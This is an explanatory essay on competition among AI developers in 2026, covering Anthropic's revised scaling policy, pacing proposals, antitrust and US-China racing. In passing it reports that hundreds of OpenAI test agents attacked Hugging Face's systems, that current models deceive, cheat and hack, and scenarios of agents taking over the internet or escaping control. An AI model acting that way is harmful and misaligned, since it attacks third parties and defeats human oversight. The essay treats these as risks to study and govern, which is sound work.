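These clauses show that several companies expect competition to make them want to relax safeguards and have prepared for it, though none of the clauses shows that a company has done so.

### Anthropic stops promising to act alone

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The policy always had an exception for competition, although many people understood it as a promise to pause even if nobody else did. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic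 widened it to cover any developer about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It separates the safety measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model. Anthropic had previously said it would require this of itself once its models became capable enough. It kept the protections already in place, including filters that block help with biological weapons.

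The main reason Anthropic gives for changing its policy is competition. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet. Its other reasons were that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, the US government had become less interested in regulation, and nobody could yet achieve the highest level of security. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

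Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case that the model is safe, in which case Anthropic will at least match them. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is among the most dangerous situations in Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI races. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations.

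These promises may soon matter. One way a model can count as capable enough is if AI is already helping to double the rate of AI progress and further acceleration seems likely. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is uncertain, but it is right at the doubling threshold.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, commented that he had been right to call the policy empty. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, replied to this kind of objection in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought the commitments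 were binding.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains why it thinks it is justified in going ahead. But a report that a model is too dangerous would attract much less attention than a pause, and Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing similar reports.

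Version 3 is the clearest evidence that competition has reduced what a company is willing to promise, because Anthropic itself says so. But it isn't evidence that Anthropic now does less on safety. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company completed one of its new, nonbinding goals almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters.

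Any developer could make Anthropic's argument, and if they all do, none will pause. By December 2026 OpenAI was also arguing that a company holding back alone could lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Both companies now want common rules, which would at least remove this reason for not pausing.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes competition can also make companies safer, through a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. He accepts that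 a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but thinks the Race to the Top is a powerful way to counteract it.

Safety could help a company compete for skilled researchers, who have plenty of job offers. But the evidence for Amodei's account is mostly his own recollection, and he has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic makes its rivals safer.

Safety frameworks are the best test, because they did spread. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and by October 2025 thirteen organisations had one. Governments probably deserve much of the credit, although Anthropic counts this as a success for its policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks that month. Recruits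 and customers may have mattered too, but the summit deadline explains the timing much better.

Some companies also adopted filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. More recently, OpenAI let outside assessors work inside the company a month after Anthropic did, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). This is more impressive because outsiders with that much access may find something embarrassing.

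Companies appear to copy each other's exceptions for competition as well as their precautions. Anthropic had a narrow exception in 2023 and a broader one in 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added theirs in 2025.

The race to the top seems to work best for practices that take little time. Anthropic comes close to acknowledging this in its current policy. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but "will not necessarily delay" a model to do so. A filter can spread this way, but a three-month release delay probably can't unless customers or recruits value it enough to make up for the lost sales.

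### Laws that set a minimum

A law can help where companies don't copy each other's safety commitments, because it applies to rivals at the same time. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, has similar aims and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

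The race to the top contributed to these laws. Voluntary frameworks gave legislators a model, and Anthropic supported both bills. The laws also address late reporting, one of the problems described above. Publishing a report three weeks after releasing a powerful model, as Google did in 2025, would now probably break California law, so a company gains much less by delaying the report.

SB 53 doesn't say how many weeks a company must spend on testing, or how much risk is too much. A company can be fined for ignoring its own safety framework, but it can also publish a weaker one if it explains the change. The threat of fines may discourage ambitious promises, since a company that promises less can be fined for less. Anthropic keeps the document it uses to comply with SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

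Both laws apply mainly to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) notes that start-ups say this threshold doesn't really spare them the extra work. The threshold also has a safety drawback, because a company with little revenue but rich investors could train a very capable model and still be largely exempt.

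Amodei now thinks disclosure is not enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he compares AI to aircraft and proposes that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. If every competitor had to pass the same tests, no company could gain an advantage by skipping them.

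## The 2026 call to slow down, and what followed

People proposed slowing AI down several years before any leading company agreed. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, observed that people who feared a dangerous AI often tried to build a safe one first, and argued that not building the dangerous one was at least worth considering. In March 2023 an open letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, argued that the United States had to compete.

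Later that year, *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a pause that would begin only if a model failed its developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. That developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause similar work until adequate precautions were in place. The scheme could be voluntary, or it could rely on a contract, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett thought competition law would be a serious obstacle, as it proved to be in 2026.

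### How rival companies came to agree

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a blog post, *When AI Builds Itself*, warning that AI systems might soon design and build their own successors with little human help, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. According to Scientific American, Anthropic thought the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". This was a change of emphasis from Anthropic's earlier argument that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid squandering their advantage.

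In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's systems. An independent review by METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

About a week after news of the attack, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published an open letter about pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considered this a strength, because people who doubted that it was time to slow down could still sign.

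Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. By one count based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed within a day or so, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but the signatories included many of the most senior researchers.

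Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was far too mild. He argued that security measures would be useless against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He also argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, somebody would close it. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger, but he doubted that a blunter one would have attracted the same people.

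The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem the same way. Governments had already delayed some products. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. These measures restricted who could use the models, which is easier than restricting how fast a company develops the next one.

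The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wanted the companies to go further. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, they urged frontier developers to coordinate their pace, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Eight days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (*After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

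### Amodei's three steps

Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation, and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He did not present this timeline as a calculation, so it deserves some caution.

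He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have something to study, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

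The first step in his plan is for every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with much the same access as employees. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company was keeping its promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

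Evaluators could let rivals believe each other's promises, though they do not slow the race by themselves. Credible promises may be nearly enough to slow it if the race is an assurance game, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.

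The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. ABC News lists several versions that Amodei discussed, in order of difficulty. Countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through an international standards body. The hardest version is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei argued that each country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared this to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

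### How much slowing a lead allows

Amodei attached a condition to the second step. According to Bauschard's (2026) summary in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow down only by the lead their companies hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, China could get ahead.

Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and that both sides normally make one month's progress every month. If the Americans drop to half speed, their lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts a year. They make six months' progress in that year, which gives them six extra months for safety work. If they stopped completely, the lead would last six months and they would gain the same amount of time, so slowing down more gently spreads out the extra time without adding to it.

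More generally, if the lead is L months, the Americans move at a fraction r of normal speed and the Chinese at a fraction q, then the lead lasts

L/(q − r) months, provided that q is greater than r.

The table shows the result if China carries on at full speed.

| American lead | Three-quarters speed | Half speed | Complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
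| 18 months | 72 months | 36 months | 18 months |

The extra year or two that Amodei wants would therefore require a lead of the same length. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has suggested the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only if Washington closes loopholes in its controls on chips and cloud computing. This helps explain why the essay about slowing down also included a request that Washington not sell powerful chips to China.

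The formula also shows why the third step matters. With a six-month lead, if China slowed to three-quarters speed while the Americans went at half speed, the lead would last two years instead of one. If both slowed by the same amount, the lead would never run out.

Amodei's condition closely resembles the version of the Armstrong model in which every team knows every other team's capability. In both, the leader can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. But a team in the model knows exactly how large its lead is, whereas a real government that used its whole lead might discover too late that it had overestimated it. Even if its estimate was right, the two countries would be level just as AI was becoming most powerful.

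Bauschard objects that "a lead in AI" is too vague to ration in this way. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other had more robots in its factories. He adds that a very large American lead might frighten China into attacking before it was too late.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the condition measures the wrong thing. In his view, the United States is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times as much AI compute as China. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which could make its research about 1.9 times as fast. If so, an American company that slowed to half speed would still move at 95% of the Chinese pace, and a six-month lead would last ten years.

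Compute also determines how much a country can use the AI it has built. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and China uses half of its unit for research. If the United States used the same amount for research, it would have 8.5 units left for running AI, 17 times as much as China.

An advantage this large should have produced a growing lead, but the lead is still short. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research, so the advantage may only be starting to have an effect. He also warns that China could erase much of the lead overnight by stealing a model or copying research secrets. Slowing down might therefore even protect the lead, by giving American companies time to improve their security. His argument suggests that they could slow down modestly without losing the lead, as long as the chip controls hold and someone notices in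 time if they fail.

### Pauses, an accord and outside evaluators

OpenAI paused some of its work twice, neither time as part of an agreement with its rivals. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

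The first pause came before Amodei's essay. The second was a response to a particular failure, and OpenAI resumed once it had made changes, which is closer to stopping to fix a problem than to slowing down. Parrack argues that such stoppages, along with a cancelled release, may have delayed OpenAI as much as a steadier pace would have.

The US government preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training frontier models should have:

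- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalty for breaking it and sets no limit on the pace of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

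The accord may still make it harder for a company to abandon outside evaluation quietly. Two signatories soon had evaluators in place. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information before publication and ask for delays.

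How much these evaluators can tell the public will depend on the redactions. METR's October assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, but METR could still publish its conclusion, and having an evaluator who has seen the evidence is better than having no evaluator.

In his November sequel, Amodei proposed five principles for a law. Companies should assess their risks, submit to testing and audits, admit embedded evaluators, obey speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier. The last two go well beyond the White House accord. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken voluntary first steps towards this framework, which it hoped to make more formal over time. One such step is working with embedded evaluators, and the company's November pause in the general release of new advanced models is also consistent with the framework.

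### Whether AI slowed down

By November there was little sign that AI progress had slowed. METR's time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the release added about four months' worth of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled that score within days.

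Releases were still frequent too, and Google DeepMind's rapid run of Gemini 4 models came after Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's direction.

These figures are not a fair test of everything the companies promised. Much of the work behind a model released in November would have been done before the essay appeared, and progress might have been faster still without OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic's pause in general releases came too late to affect most of the data. But delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow research, since a company can keep using an unreleased model to help build the next one. This is the process Amodei most wants to slow, and outsiders have few ways to measure it.

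### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree on how fast to improve their products, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

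On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They allege an agreement to slow down that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They want a court order against the agreement and damages of three times their losses. The alleged harm would fall on paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

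The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. That inference seems harsh, since a careful company ought to ask whether its plans are legal. The plaintiffs also treat OpenAI's decision to go ahead without a waiver as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

A bigger difficulty for the plaintiffs is that working together on safety is different from agreeing on a pace of development. Several chief executives can publicly call for the industry to slow down while each remains free to decide what to do. It is also hard to see what subscribers lost if the models kept improving at the usual rate, so the November figures could help the defendants even though they may disappoint supporters of pacing.

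An actual agreement on speed would be harder to defend. Courts judge many agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Safety may not count as a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. The companies might defend a speed limit with a similar argument.

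Encouragement from politicians does not make an agreement legal either. Under the White House accord, the companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the president's approval does not replace an exemption from Congress. The state lawmakers who asked companies to coordinate also could not exempt them from federal law.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a new exemption. Some thought the existing rules could separate real safety work from an excuse to stop competing. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The most common view was that the government should provide guidance instead. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan.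 At least one expert was open to a formal exemption for explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope without one. Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", are much less sympathetic to it in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Another of the Chamber's experts suggested regulating AI directly. This has a clear advantage over an exemption because, if the law limits the pace of development, the companies don't have to agree on a limit, and a developer that refuses to join them can't race ahead. Guidance would still be useful for safety research and common tests, where the companies need to talk to each other but not to agree on a pace.

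### Who would benefit

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture (an industry shaping the rules to suit itself) in October 2025, long before Amodei's essay. He said the company was using fear to win regulation that damaged start-ups. He was much happier with the White House accord, saying that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya made a similar complaint about the essay, saying that it would concentrate power in Anthropic. He had a point, because a speed limit that applied equally to everyone would tend to keep the leading companies in front, and Anthropic was one of them. But Altman and Musk also backed the plan, although they had less to gain from keeping the companies in their current order. Musk's support is slightly weaker evidence, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.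 The plan could be good policy even if it helped Anthropic.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but opposes letting AI companies police themselves. He notes that Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public, so its concern had not outweighed its commercial ambitions. Basu reports that OpenAI put off its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately.

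Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the officials who work inside banks, but those officials are there because the government requires it. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned far less than the staff they worked beside, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the industry paid them properly, they might be reluctant to criticise it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

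The Enron comparison suggests that a legal requirement alone would not be enough. The law already required Enron to have an auditor, but Enron chose and paid the auditor. Amodei also wants governments to require embedded evaluators, so he and Karpf are closer on this point than Karpf implies. The harder problem is to find evaluators with enough expertise who don't depend on the companies for money or future jobs. A public agency could appoint them and charge the companies a fee, though it would still have to compete with the companies' salaries.

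Other critics think slowing down would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a slowdown would make the United States less likely to reach superintelligence first. He also thinks the plan leaves no room for open-weight models, because it assumes that an owner can withdraw a model if something goes wrong. He writes that China already leads in these models and that developing countries are quickly adopting them.

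His first objection applies much more strongly to a slowdown that ignores China than to Amodei's, which is supposed to end before the lead runs out. His point about open models is harder to answer, because a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while also trying to cut off its chips and widen the American lead. Amodei's condition makes this tension hard to avoid. A longer lead would give American companies more time to slow down, but the chip controls that might provide it also give China a reason to distrust the offer.

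## The United States and China

American policy since early 2025 has treated AI as a contest that the United States must win, which helps explain why China distrusts Amodei's plan.

### What each government says and does

Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI and called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The plan, *Winning the Race*, came out that July. The New York Times reported Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Trump also insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead.

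American actions have been less consistent. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. But *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) found that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI. Private investors were spending far more. Abiri reports that they put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI.

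The United States also restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but it has repeatedly loosened these controls and now lets Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing, and a government that put winning above everything else would probably have blocked these exports.

It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 but was trained on chips less powerful than the best American ones. Abiri puts the training cost at $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, although DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher. He thinks the controls pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. He may be right, but American companies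 can copy those methods and run them on many more chips, so the controls could still be helping the United States.

China's leaders also describe AI as a contest. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI was a strategic technology, and urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software. He also warned of unprecedented risks.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas, but would still let foreigners use them through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source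 exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Much of the evidence suggests that China cares more about using AI widely than about reaching AGI first. The official headline on Xi's Politburo speech called for AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications". In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships are consistent with a desire to spread its technology. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models, which would be surprising if they expected a winner-take-all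 race.

Rendall and colleagues add that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat.

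There is also evidence that some people in China do want AGI. In 2025 Eddie Wu, who runs the technology company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used this plan to argue against a moratorium. As early as 2018, Xi told officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies.

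Alibaba isn't the Chinese government, and "the high ground" could mean better factories as easily as AGI. But China's public silence about a race is also weak evidence of its intentions. As Abiri points out, Beijing makes policy in private, so outsiders have to guess what it intends from speeches and published rules. Rendall and colleagues also cite the absence of the strict secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race, though the October draft is a small step towards such controls.

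The Chinese state probably isn't making an all-out attempt to build AGI first, though some leading Chinese companies are trying to build it. The distinction may matter less as AI improves. A government that wants AI agents in every factory and office will pay for better agents, and could end up with AGI without having made it a national goal.

### The case for racing

The main premises of the argument for racing are that AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage, that the rival won't stop, that the leader can keep its lead, and that the winner will control what it builds.

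Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owners complete dominance over everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this would require AI to increase military power very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher. Otherwise the losing country could still threaten to retaliate.

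Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the size of the lead may matter more than who reaches AGI first. If AI improves through a series of levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. They add that military strength depends partly on how many weapons a country has, and that slow progress in robotics could limit how quickly it can manufacture them.

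Katzke and Futerman accept the premise for the sake of argument, but argue that it is a reason not to race. If an American AI could soon disarm China, China would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the AI was ready. They think the United States could avoid this danger in only three ways.

- China might not realise how powerful superintelligence would be. But then China wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
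- The United States might keep its project secret. But spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, and a huge data centre is hard to hide.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

A preventive attack is far from certain. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many of the world's advanced chips are made there.

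The second premise, that the rival won't stop, is partly a prediction about how China would respond to American behaviour. If the United States races, Chinese leaders have more reason to think they must race too, so acting on the prediction could make it come true.

Katzke and Futerman show with an example how much depends on this prediction. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will choose the 10% risk. But if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, the same leaders would choose not to build one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They reasonably think no country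 is in that position, but their argument offers little help to a government that believes it is.

The third premise is that a lead will last. According to Stanford University figures that Abiri cites, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a popular ranking by users fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap has to shrink once both countries' models get nearly every question right. More recent estimates also suggest the lead is short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public in December 2026.

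A rival can also catch up by stealing the leader's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a powerful government. They put AI companies at level two or three in 2025. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing gains the United States little if China can steal the work, and that China has more reason to attack if it can't.

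The best reply is that an AI that speeds up its own development could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. This is more plausible now than in 2025, because METR estimates that Anthropic is already progressing about twice as fast as it used to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast progress would also make it harder for anyone to keep control.

So the case for racing relies heavily on the fourth premise, that the winner will control its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a loss of control would be more likely, and do more damage, in the same circumstances that make racing attractive, though they don't estimate how likely it is. An AI strong enough to defeat any army would be very dangerous if it escaped control, and if it became that strong suddenly, researchers would have little time to learn how to control it.

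A race would also make safety research less useful. Discovering that a model is dangerous does little good if its developers are going to release it anyway. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Supporters of racing reply that researchers need powerful models to study, and that those models can help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this argument seriously, but point out that technical research can't solve every problem, such as how to negotiate a treaty with China. The argument also seems to support reaching a new level of AI and then staying there for a while, which is difficult in a race.

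Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could harm the country that built it. Many Americans who favour racing want to protect democracy from a Chinese victory. But the few people in charge of an American superintelligence would have an advantage over other Americans similar to their advantage over China, and Katzke and Futerman warn that this would make a coup much easier. The danger exists at any pace of development, but a hurried, secret project would leave less time to put limits on those in charge.

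### When losing control harms both sides

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to compare these views. The first table shows the race as its supporters see it. Each pair of numbers gives the payoff to the United States first, then the payoff to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The race between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 points by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

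If a race by either country could lead to a loss of control that harms both, each country loses an illustrative 2 points whenever at least one of them races.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| United States races | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

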